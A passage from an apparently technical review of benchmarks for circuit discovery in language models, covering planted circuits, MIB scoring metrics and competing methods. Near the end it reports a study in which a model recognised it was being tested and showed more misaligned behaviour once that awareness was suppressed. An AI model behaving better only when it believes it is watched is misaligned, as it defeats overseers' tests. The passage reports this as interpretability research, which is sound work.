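Keeping the top three edges gives precision and recall of 2/3 each. Keeping the top five raises recall to 1 but lowers precision to 3/5.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a cut-off. The curve plots the share of circuit edges kept against the share of other edges kept, as the cut-off moves down the list. The area under it equals the chance that a random circuit edge scores higher than a random edge outside the circuit. Here there are 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs. Edge A scores higher than all four outside edges, C higher than three and E higher than two, so the AUROC is 9/12 = 0.75, compared with an average of 0.5 for random rankings. Conmy and colleagues used this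 measure for ACDC.

A method can have a high AUROC and still return a circuit made up mostly of wrong edges. For example, if a method ranks all 10 edges of a planted circuit below 50 of the model's 1,000 other edges and above the rest, its AUROC is 0.95. But a returned circuit large enough to include all 10 will also include those 50, so its precision will be at most 17%.

The list of correct edges is also less certain than the list of correct components. InterpBench's training controls what whole heads and MLPs do, but not which edges carry information between them. Geng and colleagues found that running only the listed edges can leave out contributions that the components normally receive, so they had to expand the planted circuits. A method may therefore lose points for finding an edge the model uses.

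### Results on planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main models. ACDC did best, though its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. A method that learns a mask over edges was close behind, and one that masks whole nodes did clearly worse. Plain EAP came last. A randomly chosen ACDC AUROC score is higher than a randomly chosen EAP score about 91% of the time. The gradients in these models were very small, which would explain EAP's poor results. They may have been small because training had continued until the models made no errors.

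Mueller and colleagues included a planted circuit in MIB too. They trained a single model with six layers of four heads to do IOI using a simplified circuit. The AUROC scores were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 |
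| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of neurons, integrated gradients | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.30 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 |

(Information flow routes, which involves no patching, scores an edge by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input.)

Exact patching did worse than random scores, which is surprising because EAP only estimates what exact patching measures. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons why exact patching doesn't always rank first. They ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it scores each edge separately, which ignores interactions between edges.

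Neither reason fully explains a score of 0.28. Using fewer examples makes the scores noisier, which should pull the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. EAP also scores each edge separately, yet it reached 0.73. A score well below 0.5 means that circuit edges tended to rank below the others, and reversing the ranking would give 0.72, in line with most of the other methods. This might be because the ranking used signed scores, which would put edges with large negative effects at the bottom. Chance may also have contributed. With 10 circuit edges among many others, for example, the AUROC of a random ranking has a standard deviation of about 0.09.

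ACDC also measures the effects of real interventions, and it did best on Gupta and colleagues' models, so exact measurement isn't the problem in general. Plain EAP also performed differently in the two studies, which suggests that a method's results on one planted model are a poor guide to its results on another.

EAP had a higher AUROC with mean ablation (0.78) than with counterfactual ablation (0.73), although Mueller and colleagues found that counterfactual ablation usually produced more faithful circuits in trained models. The faithfulness test also uses counterfactual values, so it favours methods that use them during the search. AUROC does not have this bias because it is calculated from the edge scores without further ablation.

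The choice of counterfactual may matter too. MIB changes only the second "John", so counterfactual ablation can't detect an edge that carries "Mary" from the start of the prompt, while mean ablation can. But a difference of 0.05 on one model is too small to show that mean ablation is better at finding true circuits.

### How much an easy test can show

The main objection to planted circuits is that they are much easier to separate from the rest of the model than learned ones. Gupta and colleagues measured how often patching a single component changed the output in their planted IOI model and in GPT-2 small. In the planted model, patching a component in the circuit changed at least 48% of outputs, while patching one outside it changed at most 0.1%. In GPT-2 small, the averages were 2.8% for components in the manual circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, excluding the first MLP, which affects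 nearly everything. Some components outside the manual circuit had a larger effect than some inside it.

Planted circuits are also small. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, counted the components in 84 InterpBench circuits and found an average of 1.94 per circuit, ranging from 1 to 10. By comparison, the manually identified IOI circuit has 26 heads. Each InterpBench model also does only one task, so a method never has to separate the circuit from components used for other tasks.

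This may be why methods that don't intervene on the model do well on planted circuits. In a model with one task, a correlation between two components is more likely to reflect the circuit than in a model that does thousands of things. Yin and colleagues found that their regression on stored activations recovered InterpBench circuits about as accurately as EAP and EAP-IG did. On MIB's planted model, information flow routes matched EAP-IG on inputs, but the method was far behind on most of the trained models. Bayat Makou and colleagues also note the concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary models.

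The usual defense of these tests is that a method that fails on an easy case with a known answer deserves less trust on a hard case without one. Lindner and colleagues describe compiled models as a minimum bar for a method, not a full validation. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend compiled models for testing methods but not for developing them, because a method tuned on sparse compiled weights might not work on trained ones.

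A method's failure on a planted circuit is a good reason to look for the cause, but it justifies rejecting the method only if that cause also applies to trained models. EAP can fail on a model trained to make no errors because the gradients are very small, which is weak evidence about how it performs on models with larger gradients. Exact patching scored 0.28 on MIB's planted IOI model, yet it found the most faithful IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a method might rely on something that real models have and compiled ones lack.

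Planted circuits have a clearer advantage for testing AI agents, which may remember published accounts of circuits such as IOI. Khan and colleagues left out the IOI models for this reason and gave agents the components of the other 84 circuits to explain. When choosing among five general roles, the best agent was right for 79% of components. Explaining exactly what each component did was harder, and no agent scored above 0.59 out of 1.

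Gupta and colleagues suggest making the tests more realistic by training models that each contain many circuits. A discovery method would then have to distinguish the components for one task from those that serve other tasks.

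## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A planted circuit shows whether a method can find the right edges in an easy model. Comparing methods on ordinary models is harder, partly because researchers test circuits in many different ways. Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 so that researchers could test every method on the same prompts and score it the same way. One of its two tracks tests how well methods locate causal variables, such as the carry in addition. The other ranks circuit discovery methods on a public leaderboard.

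### Tasks, models and rules

The circuit track has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). Mueller and colleagues chose the first two because researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two to cover less-studied tasks. The arithmetic prompts ask for the sum or difference of two numbers with up to two digits. The colour questions contain their own answers ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so the model only has to pick the matching letter. ARC asks school science questions in the same multiple-choice format, with an easy set and a harder "challenge" set.

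There are four trained models, plus the small model with a planted IOI circuit. MIB pairs a trained model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, which leaves 12 combinations:

| Task | Models | Training prompts | Private test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | Llama | 34,400 | 1,000 |
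| Subtraction | Llama | 17,400 | 1,000 |
| Colour questions | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 110 | 50 |
| ARC, easy | Gemma, Llama | 2,251 | 1,188 |
| ARC, challenge | Llama | 1,119 | 586 |

Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual partner, so two methods can't end up solving different versions of a task.

Each task has a public test set and a private one of the same size. Researchers can use the public set as often as they like, but they must upload their circuits to the leaderboard to get a score on the private set. The private IOI prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data. The private set of colour questions is so small that minor differences between methods on that task mean little.

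For each combination of model and task, an entry needs nine circuits, which may keep at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model, respectively. Researchers can instead upload one importance score per component, and the organisers build the circuit at each size from the highest-scoring components.

Some methods choose edges, some choose whole nodes and some choose single dimensions of a node's output, so MIB needs a common measure of size. It uses a weighted edge count:

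size = sum over the circuit's edges of (dimensions kept in the sending node / all dimensions in that node)

Dividing by the number of edges in the model turns this into a percentage. Keeping a node counts as keeping all of its outgoing edges. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the model's 32,491 edges. Keeping only 192 of the 768 dimensions of that head's output would count as about 102 edges.

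### Two summaries of one curve

Faithfulness measures a single circuit, but a discovery method produces a whole series of circuits of different sizes. Mueller and colleagues also point out that people want two different things from a circuit. Some are looking for the part of the model responsible for doing the task well. Others want the smallest part that copies the model's behaviour, including its failures. MIB has a score for each aim:

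CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

C_k is the circuit that keeps a share *k* of the edges, and *f* is its faithfulness. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve from k = 0 to k = 1, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1 over the same range, and 0 is best.

The trapezoidal rule estimates these areas from a few measured sizes. For each pair of neighbouring sizes, it multiplies the gap between them by the average of the two values. Take two invented methods and four sizes. The first method recovers most of the behaviour with very small circuits, while the second starts late and then overshoots:

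| Size of circuit | Faithfulness, early curve | Faithfulness, late curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The gaps between the sizes are 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9, so the CPRs are

early: 0.009 × 0.7 + 0.09 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.99

late: 0.009 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.15

For CMD, the early curve's distances from 1 are 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the late curve's are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0:

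early: 0.009 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01

late: 0.009 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24

The late curve scores better than the early curve on CPR but worse on CMD, because its overshoot improves the first score and worsens the second. Both metrics give nearly all their weight to circuits containing more than a tenth of the model, so the early curve's success at 0.1% adds almost nothing to its CPR.

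For any one series of circuits, CPR is at most 1 + CMD, because a curve's average height can't exceed 1 by more than its average distance from 1. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the published scores for EAP-IG on inputs are a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03, so they must come from different circuits. A researcher can, for example, rank edges by signed score for CPR, which leaves out those that work against the answer, and by absolute score for CMD, which keeps them.

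### The 2025 baselines

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list private-set scores for the main baselines. The averages below come from their results, which combine addition and subtraction and so have 11 scores per method:

| Method | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG on inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 1.30 | 0.09 |
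| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Node-level attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.89 | not listed |
| Node-level attribution patching | 0.59 | not listed |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Random order | not listed | 0.72 |

EAP-IG on inputs has the best average on both scores, with a large lead on CPR but a tiny one on CMD, where plain EAP nearly matches it. CMD leaves little room for improvement on some tasks, such as arithmetic with Llama, where both versions of EAP-IG already score 0.00. Uniform gradient sampling, a mask-learning method, also did well in Mueller and colleagues' original comparison.

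Edge-level circuits did better overall than node-level ones, perhaps partly because of how MIB counts size. One head from the first layer of GPT-2 small accounts for more than 1% of the edges, too many for any of the four smallest circuits, whereas an edge-level circuit can keep just the few connections it needs. In 7 of the 11 results, plain node-level attribution patching has a CPR of 0.30 or less, close to the roughly 0.25 that Arora and colleagues calculate for a random order. A random order gets this score only because faithfulness must rise from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

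Node-level methods sometimes score higher than edge-level ones. On the colour questions in Llama, node-level attribution patching with integrated gradients has a CPR of 1.87, against 1.05 for EAP-IG on inputs. The node-level method is also slightly ahead in Gemma, though both results are based on 50 questions.

### The BlackboxNLP shared task

Later in 2025, MIB became the basis for a competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track. The teams combined existing edge scores, used them to choose edges more carefully, or scored something larger than an edge, but none invented a new way to score a single edge.

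Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined methods in three ways:

- **Parallel:** score every edge with EAP and both versions of EAP-IG, and merge the three scores. A plain average worked better than a weighted average, the maximum or the minimum.
- **Sequential:** run EAP-IG on inputs, which is fast, and use its scores as the starting point for edge pruning, which is slower but more precise.
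- **Hybrid:** average the scores from all four methods, including the edge pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores.

Averaging helps if the methods make different mistakes, since an edge that one method overrates will usually get a lower score from the others.

The second team, Nikankin and colleagues, kept the same scores but changed how they used them to choose edges. An edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others, which makes it unclear whether the edge helps or hurts the task. They drew many new samples from the training prompts, scored the edges on each sample, and discarded edges whose sign wasn't consistent. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score. This limits how many edges that work against the answer can enter the circuit. They also replaced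 the usual greedy selection with integer linear programming, which optimises the whole set of edges at once.

Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from the input embeddings to the logits. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, adjusts the signals passed along one path so that only that path's contribution is removed or replaced with its counterfactual value. Ordinary edge patching can't isolate a path because patching an edge affects every path that uses it.

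Each team skipped some combinations of model and task. These are the results where the entries overlap:

| Method | CPR, IOI, GPT-2 | CPR, IOI, Qwen | CPR, colours, Qwen | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 | CMD, IOI, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG on inputs (baseline) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exact edge patching (baseline) | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | not listed | not listed |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
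| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Sign-stable edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

The hybrid ensemble has the best CPR in all three columns, but it has results only for these three combinations, all on the two smallest models. Path scoring did well in GPT-2 small and failed in Qwen, where its IOI circuits were barely better than those from a random order.

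Sign-stable selection has the widest coverage, with nine results. Its CPR is higher than that of EAP-IG on inputs in seven of them. Its CMD is better in three, equal in three and worse in three, although Arad and colleagues call its CMD scores especially strong. The three improvements are each 0.01, while on the colour questions in Llama its CMD is much worse, at 0.45 against 0.14. On most of these tasks, CMD scores were already so close to the best possible value that the metric could hardly separate good methods.

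Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the score. They didn't compare running times, but a hybrid ensemble needs three attribution methods and a training run, so a researcher with a large model might reasonably settle for EAP-IG.

In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* added results for RelP on the five Llama tasks. Compared with the methods in the original MIB paper, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. The newer paper gave no CPR scores, so its results can't be compared with a ranking based on CPR.

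### Matryoshka Attribution takes the lead

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that the edge-level version of Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), which learns one ordering of components for circuits of every size, ranked first on the leaderboard. Its average CPR on the private test set was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led by 46% to 343% in every combination of model and task.

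They also tuned other methods themselves and compared MAttr with them on the public test set. MAttr was significantly better on CPR than all of them, for both nodes and edges. This is solid evidence for its advantage on CPR specifically.

An average faithfulness of 5.6 is strange for a circuit, though. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on a set of IOI prompts, and 0.5 with every edge ablated. A circuit with a faithfulness of 5.6 would have a logit difference of 0.5 + 5.6 × 3.5 = 20.1. The full model gives the right name about 55 times the probability of the wrong one, while the circuit would give it about 500 million times the probability. Since CPR can't exceed 1 + CMD, the average CMD of these circuits must be at least 4.6, far worse than the 0.72 of a random order.

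This happens because MAttr was trained to maximise the logit difference, so it keeps whatever favours the right answer and leaves out whatever works against it, such as the negative name movers. MIB's private test set can't prevent this, because it stops researchers from fitting their methods to the test prompts but not to the formula for the score.

Arora and colleagues describe two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a large overshoot at some circuit sizes can make up for failure at others. CPR also measures area on a linear scale, although MIB's circuit sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic one. Half of that area lies between 50% and 100% of the model, and less than 1% lies below a circuit size of 1%.

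This is why they also score circuits by the share of prompts on which the right answer still beats the counterfactual one. The formula for this score, which they call compactness, is

compactness = sum over neighbouring sizes of (log k₂ − log k₁) × (average of the two shares), divided by (log of the largest size − log of the smallest)

Suppose the shares are 0.80, 0.95, 1 and 1 at sizes of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. These sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so compactness is the average of 0.875, 0.975 and 1, which is 0.95. Overshoot can't raise compactness, because a share can't exceed 1.

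Like accuracy, compactness misses effects too small to change the answer, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. If a circuit halves the logit difference on every prompt without changing any answer, its compactness doesn't fall.

CPR and compactness can conflict. Arora and colleagues trained two older mask methods at a single target size, and both had high CPR but lower compactness than plain attribution patching. Increasing the penalty on circuit size improved their compactness but reduced their CPR. MAttr had the highest CPR for every kind of component Arora and colleagues tried, from whole heads and MLPs to SAE features. It is also competitive with integrated gradients on compactness, so its success doesn't depend entirely on overshoot.

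### A challenge from JuntaLearner

A month later, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's released circuits with those of JuntaLearner, their method for finding sets of components that do the most damage when noised. They used MIB's 12 combinations and reported 1 − CMD, so higher is better. The scores summed to 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, which correspond to average CMDs of 0.24 and 0.92. MAttr was ahead on CPR, but most of that lead came from the part of its curve above 1.

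CMD doesn't fix the problem with circuit size, because it uses the same ordinary scale as CPR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore introduced the circuit recognition score (CRS), which borrows an idea from search engines and drug screening, where a ranking is useful only if the good results come near the top:

CRS = (sum over sizes of w × min(1, f)) / (sum of w)

The weight *w* of each size is its local spacing on a logarithmic scale, so going from 0.1% to 1% of the model counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. Faithfulness above 1 counts as 1. In the invented example, the four sizes are evenly spaced on this scale and have equal weights, so CRS is a plain average:

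early: (0.5 + 0.9 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.85

late: (0 + 0.2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.55

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found a real pair of curves that shows the reversal, for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards. The other stays at 0 until the circuit has about 1% of the components and then overshoots. The table compares them with the invented pair:

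| Score (higher is better) | Invented, early | Invented, late | Qwen3, early | Qwen3, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

In the Qwen3 example, even CMD slightly favours the late curve, because that curve overshoots only a little and its failure at the smallest circuit sizes has little effect on the score when size is measured on a linear scale. Only CRS ranks the early curve first in both pairs.

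CRS has weaknesses too. Because it caps faithfulness at 1, a circuit that far overshoots the model at a given size gets the same credit as one that matches it. If the late curve reached 14 instead of 1.4 at a size of 10%, its CRS would still be 0.55, while its CMD would rise from 0.24 to about 6.5. CRS also gives a lot of weight to sizes that may be too small for any circuit to do the task. GPT-2 small has 157 nodes, counting the embedding, so MIB's three smallest sizes are each less than one node.

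### Weighing the two methods

The difference between 9.1 and 1.0 fairly counts against MAttr's circuits as copies of the model, but it doesn't show that JuntaLearner is better at finding small circuits that can do the task. MAttr's average faithfulness curve on MIB rises earlier than JuntaLearner's, so MAttr has the higher CRS on faithfulness. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who designed CRS, acknowledge that MAttr does better on this part of the comparison.

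On their own 15 combinations, which use only attention heads, MAttr's average curve instead starts below the other methods' curves at small sizes. They trained MAttr on these combinations with the settings its developers had published for MIB, so tuning it for these tasks might have improved its results.

JuntaLearner also did better than MAttr on MIB at removing a behaviour. It scored higher on kill, which measures how much noising a circuit damages its own task, and on net, which measures how specific that damage is, whether the summary was CPR, CMD or CRS. This evidence is weaker than the faithfulness results. Some of these tests on the colour questions and ARC used as few as 17 prompt pairs. They also left out the MLPs, because patching the first MLP in GPT-2 small destroys performance on every task. Kill and net are also closer to JuntaLearner's training than to MAttr's.

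The leaderboard and the October comparison also differ in that MAttr's 5.6 is for edge-level circuits on the private test set, while the CMD results are for node-level circuits on the public test set. JuntaLearner was trained once per combination, with little tuning, so its scores may understate what it can do. Its average CMD of 0.24 is much worse than the 0.07 that EAP-IG on inputs achieved with edges in 2025, although node-level circuits have less freedom to match the model.

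Arad and colleagues consider CPR more useful for finding components that make the model perform well, and CMD more useful for explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. By that standard, MAttr is the best method on the leaderboard for finding high-performing components, but its released circuits are a poor choice for explaining the whole algorithm. This weakness may be due to the training objective rather than the method. MAttr works with any user-defined loss, so researchers could train it to match the full model's logit difference instead of maximising it, then compare its CMD with that of EAP-IG and JuntaLearner on circuits of the same kind.

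## The case for a continually updated benchmark

A living benchmark is one whose maintainers keep revising its tasks, models, test data or scores. Mueller and colleagues call the MIB leaderboard a "living public artifact", but on the project's website they propose MIB as a "stable standard", and it is hard to be both. A leaderboard can gain new methods for years while its tests stay the same.

The argument for changing the tests as well goes roughly like this:

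1. If the tasks stay fixed, researchers end up tuning their methods to them.
2. Some of MIB's tasks no longer separate good methods from one another.
3. Its models are getting old.
4. Flaws in a score show only once methods optimise it.
5. The organisers therefore need to keep revising the tasks, models and scores.

MIB limits each user to two submissions a week to discourage "hill-climbing", which means making repeated small changes and keeping those that raise the score on the private test set. One user can still make about 100 submissions a year. Neither the limit nor the private prompts can protect against a flawed scoring formula, which let MAttr's circuits score so high on CPR.

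CMD scores, where 0 is perfect, are strong evidence that some tasks no longer separate methods. The best score is 0.04 or lower in seven of the 11 private-set results that Arad and colleagues list. On IOI in GPT-2 small, eight methods score 0.02 or 0.03. Methods have more room to improve on the science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where the best scores are 0.11 on the easy set and 0.18 on the harder one.

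Methods can score a CMD near 0 without having solved the task, because the score gives so little weight to small circuits. *MechRL* measured how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, calculated from KL divergence, and found that methods can differ widely even in GPT-2 small. On greater-than, ACDC needed 84 edges and EAP-IG needed 100. On a simple syllogism ("Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is"), ACDC needed 108, while EAP-IG fell just short of 0.9 with 3,000. Harder tasks, or a score that gives small circuits more weight, could therefore distinguish methods that CMD can't.

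MIB's trained models date from 2019 (GPT-2 small) and 2024 (the other three), and the largest has 8 billion parameters. Their age matters because methods don't rank the same way in every model. Path scoring, for example, did well on IOI in GPT-2 small but failed in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A good result on MIB's models is therefore weak evidence about models that are much larger or have a different design.

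The claim about flaws in scores is only partly right. EAP-IG already had a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2-2B in 2025, so readers could see that the score had no upper limit. But the flaw became large enough to decide the ranking only with MAttr.

### What has changed since 2025

Most of the visible change to the MIB leaderboard has been new entries, first from the BlackboxNLP shared task and then from MAttr. The latest changes to its code, in August 2025, were mostly fixes, such as one for ARC submissions. Comparisons published in September and October 2026 still used the original 12 combinations of model and task.

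The two newer scores, compactness and the circuit recognition score (CRS), each come from a paper that promoted its own method. Benchmark organisers with no competing method of their own are better placed to choose between the scores.

### What organisers could renew

The work needed to update the benchmark depends mainly on whether old entries can still be used. Entrants upload finished circuits, so the organisers can score those circuits again on new prompts. But a circuit found in one model for one task is no use for a different model or task, so adding either requires someone to run every method again.

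| What changes | Main work | What happens to old entries |
|---|---|---|
| Private prompts | Write new prompts and matching counterfactuals | Organisers rescore the uploaded circuits |
| Score | Agree on a formula | Organisers recalculate or rescore |
| Task | Build a dataset and check that the models can do it | Someone reruns each method |
| Trained model | Check its accuracy on each task | Someone reruns each method |
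| Planted circuit | Train a model around a new circuit | Someone reruns each method |

New scores take the least work to add. CPR, CMD and CRS all come from the same nine faithfulness values, so switching between them takes only arithmetic. But compactness requires running the circuits again to find the share of prompts they answer correctly.

New private prompts are easier to produce for some tasks than for others. IOI and the colour questions follow templates, so organisers can generate as many as they like, and adding to the 50 private colour questions would make those results less noisy. For addition, there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, fewer than MIB's 34,400 training prompts, so fresh sums would need larger numbers. The ARC questions come from a dataset published in 2018, and MIB's splits together are as large as that whole dataset, so anyone could probably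 work out which questions are in the private set. People would have to write new science questions to replace them.

Some new tasks would be hard to add. *MechRL* left out induction because it was so spread out in GPT-2 small that a faithful circuit needed about 16,000 edges.

Organisers could take new planted circuits from InterpBench, but those are public and mostly tiny. Private models that each contain several circuits would be a harder test, though someone would have to train them.

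### Comparing scores across versions

If the tests change every year, a higher score may only mean that the new tests are easier. LiveBench, a benchmark of what language models can do, handles this by dating its releases and comparing models on the same release. Its maintainers regularly add questions, many based on recent papers, news articles or competitions.

The same approach would work for circuit discovery. Suppose EAP-IG has a CRS of 0.70 on a 2025 release and 0.60 on a harder 2026 release, where a new method scores 0.66. Comparing 0.66 with 0.70 makes the new method look worse, but it beats EAP-IG by 0.06 on the 2026 release. Organisers would need several reference methods, because a new task may happen to suit one of them. They could also keep some tasks unchanged across releases.

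LiveBench replaces questions mainly because language models may have seen the old ones in training. The same concern applies to AI agents that have read about the IOI circuit and, more loosely, to researchers who chose a method's settings by testing it on IOI. It hardly applies to EAP-IG, which starts fresh on each task.

### Few entrants and no answer key

Few teams enter, which weakens the case for changing the benchmark often. In 2025, three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the causal variable track. With so few entrants, a test stays useful for longer, and each new task gives every team more to run.

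Organisers could take on that work by asking for code instead of circuits. The computing time would range from minutes for JuntaLearner to about 1,120 GPU-hours for one run of edge pruning on a large model. Limiting it would keep the work manageable and also favour methods that people can use in practice.

A more serious objection is that new data can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. Nobody knows the right circuit in a trained model, and faithfulness sometimes gives the worse of two circuits the higher score. Putting new names in the IOI prompts every month wouldn't change that. This is a good reason to improve the scores and build harder planted circuits before adding more prompts of the same kind. It isn't a reason to keep the benchmark fixed, since a fixed benchmark has the same flaw and never gets corrected.

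### Judging methods by what they are good for

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda's team, questions whether scores such as faithfulness measure progress. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely but was disappointed with its own and others' results. It now works on practical safety problems and tracks progress with "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models that stand in for a longer-term goal. The team thinks researchers should also judge ambitious reverse-engineering by what it achieves on tasks, rather than by how closely it approximates the model.

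Its main evidence is its own work on sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. It later concluded that nobody could say how much a lower but still non-zero error mattered. It learned more from trying to use the features. For example, it had expected classifiers built on a few features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

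The same complaint applies to faithfulness scores. It isn't clear what a researcher can do with a CMD of 0.02 that they couldn't do with one of 0.03.

Google DeepMind also gives an example of useful work that needed no circuit. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on its existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This result gives circuit methods a simple baseline to beat, though one success doesn't show that circuits are useless.

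Practical tasks can mislead too. The Google DeepMind team points out that a lie detector could get full marks by catching only models that openly write about lying, and still miss real deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the post, describes this as the main risk of the approach, because a proxy task tends to become a worse measure of its goal as people optimise for it. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways the task could fail to reflect the goal and to change the task when it does, which amounts to continually updating the benchmark.

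Other critics worry about what the approach leaves out. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers can't keep separate scores for understanding and intervention, because intervention will displace understanding. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Curiosity-driven interpretability research has proved useful in at least one case. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which use a different architecture from transformers.

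A practical task can still test understanding, so the disagreement matters less for a benchmark than it seems. The Google DeepMind team suggests predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will alter the model's behaviour in a certain way. Wang and colleagues did something close to this when they used the IOI circuit to find prompts that the model gets wrong. A circuit track could ask entrants to make such predictions and to remove one behaviour while doing as little damage as possible to others, which the net score measures. These tests would credit a method for something that people want from a circuit, and would not reward a circuit just for overshooting the full model.

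These tasks would not be easy to run at first. Someone or something has to read the circuit to make a prediction, so the result depends on the reader as well as the discovery method. Removing a behaviour avoids that problem, but the score depends on which other behaviours the organisers check.

### Checking papers and sharing tools

A leaderboard shows which method scores highest, but not why, or whether the competing methods were run with sensible settings. BlackboxNLP invited researchers to check such things in its 2026 Reproducibility Challenge, with submissions due at the end of July. Entrants could strengthen a paper's baselines, remove parts of its method to see which ones matter, try it on other models and tasks, or test it with different measures. The organisers also welcomed negative results, which a leaderboard has no way to record.

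Running a paper's code is another way to catch problems. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present MechEvalAgent, an AI system they built to do this for interpretability research. It checks whether the claims match the evidence, whether the code runs and reproduces the results, and whether the findings hold for a new model or new data. They tried it on 30 projects: ten in which AI agents replicated published work, ten in which agents explored open questions, and ten written by people.

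More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. This rate is less alarming given that agents had produced two thirds of the projects, many failures were problems like missing packages, and a check counted as passed only if all three runs of the system passed it. One failure was more serious. An agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit for acronyms, but the rerun gave 0.72, and the agent had used only some of the examples.

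MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers found, and 51 that they missed. It agreed with the reviewers more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when it couldn't run the code or could read only the final report, so running the code is worthwhile. But the reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them judged each project.

Bai and colleagues' approach would work well alongside a leaderboard. MIB scores uploaded circuits without checking how they were found, so its scores can't show whether a method does what its paper describes. An automatic rerun could check that if entrants submit their code.

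Another problem is that every research group writes its own version of each method. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CircuitKIT, a shared library from the company Lexsi Labs. The library has 13 discovery algorithms, including ACDC, EAP-IG and RelP, and stores all their results in one format. It applies six kinds of check to a circuit, because the ranking of methods by a single faithfulness score can change with the type of ablation. Six of the algorithms have been tested across several model families, but the other seven have been validated only on IOI in GPT-2.

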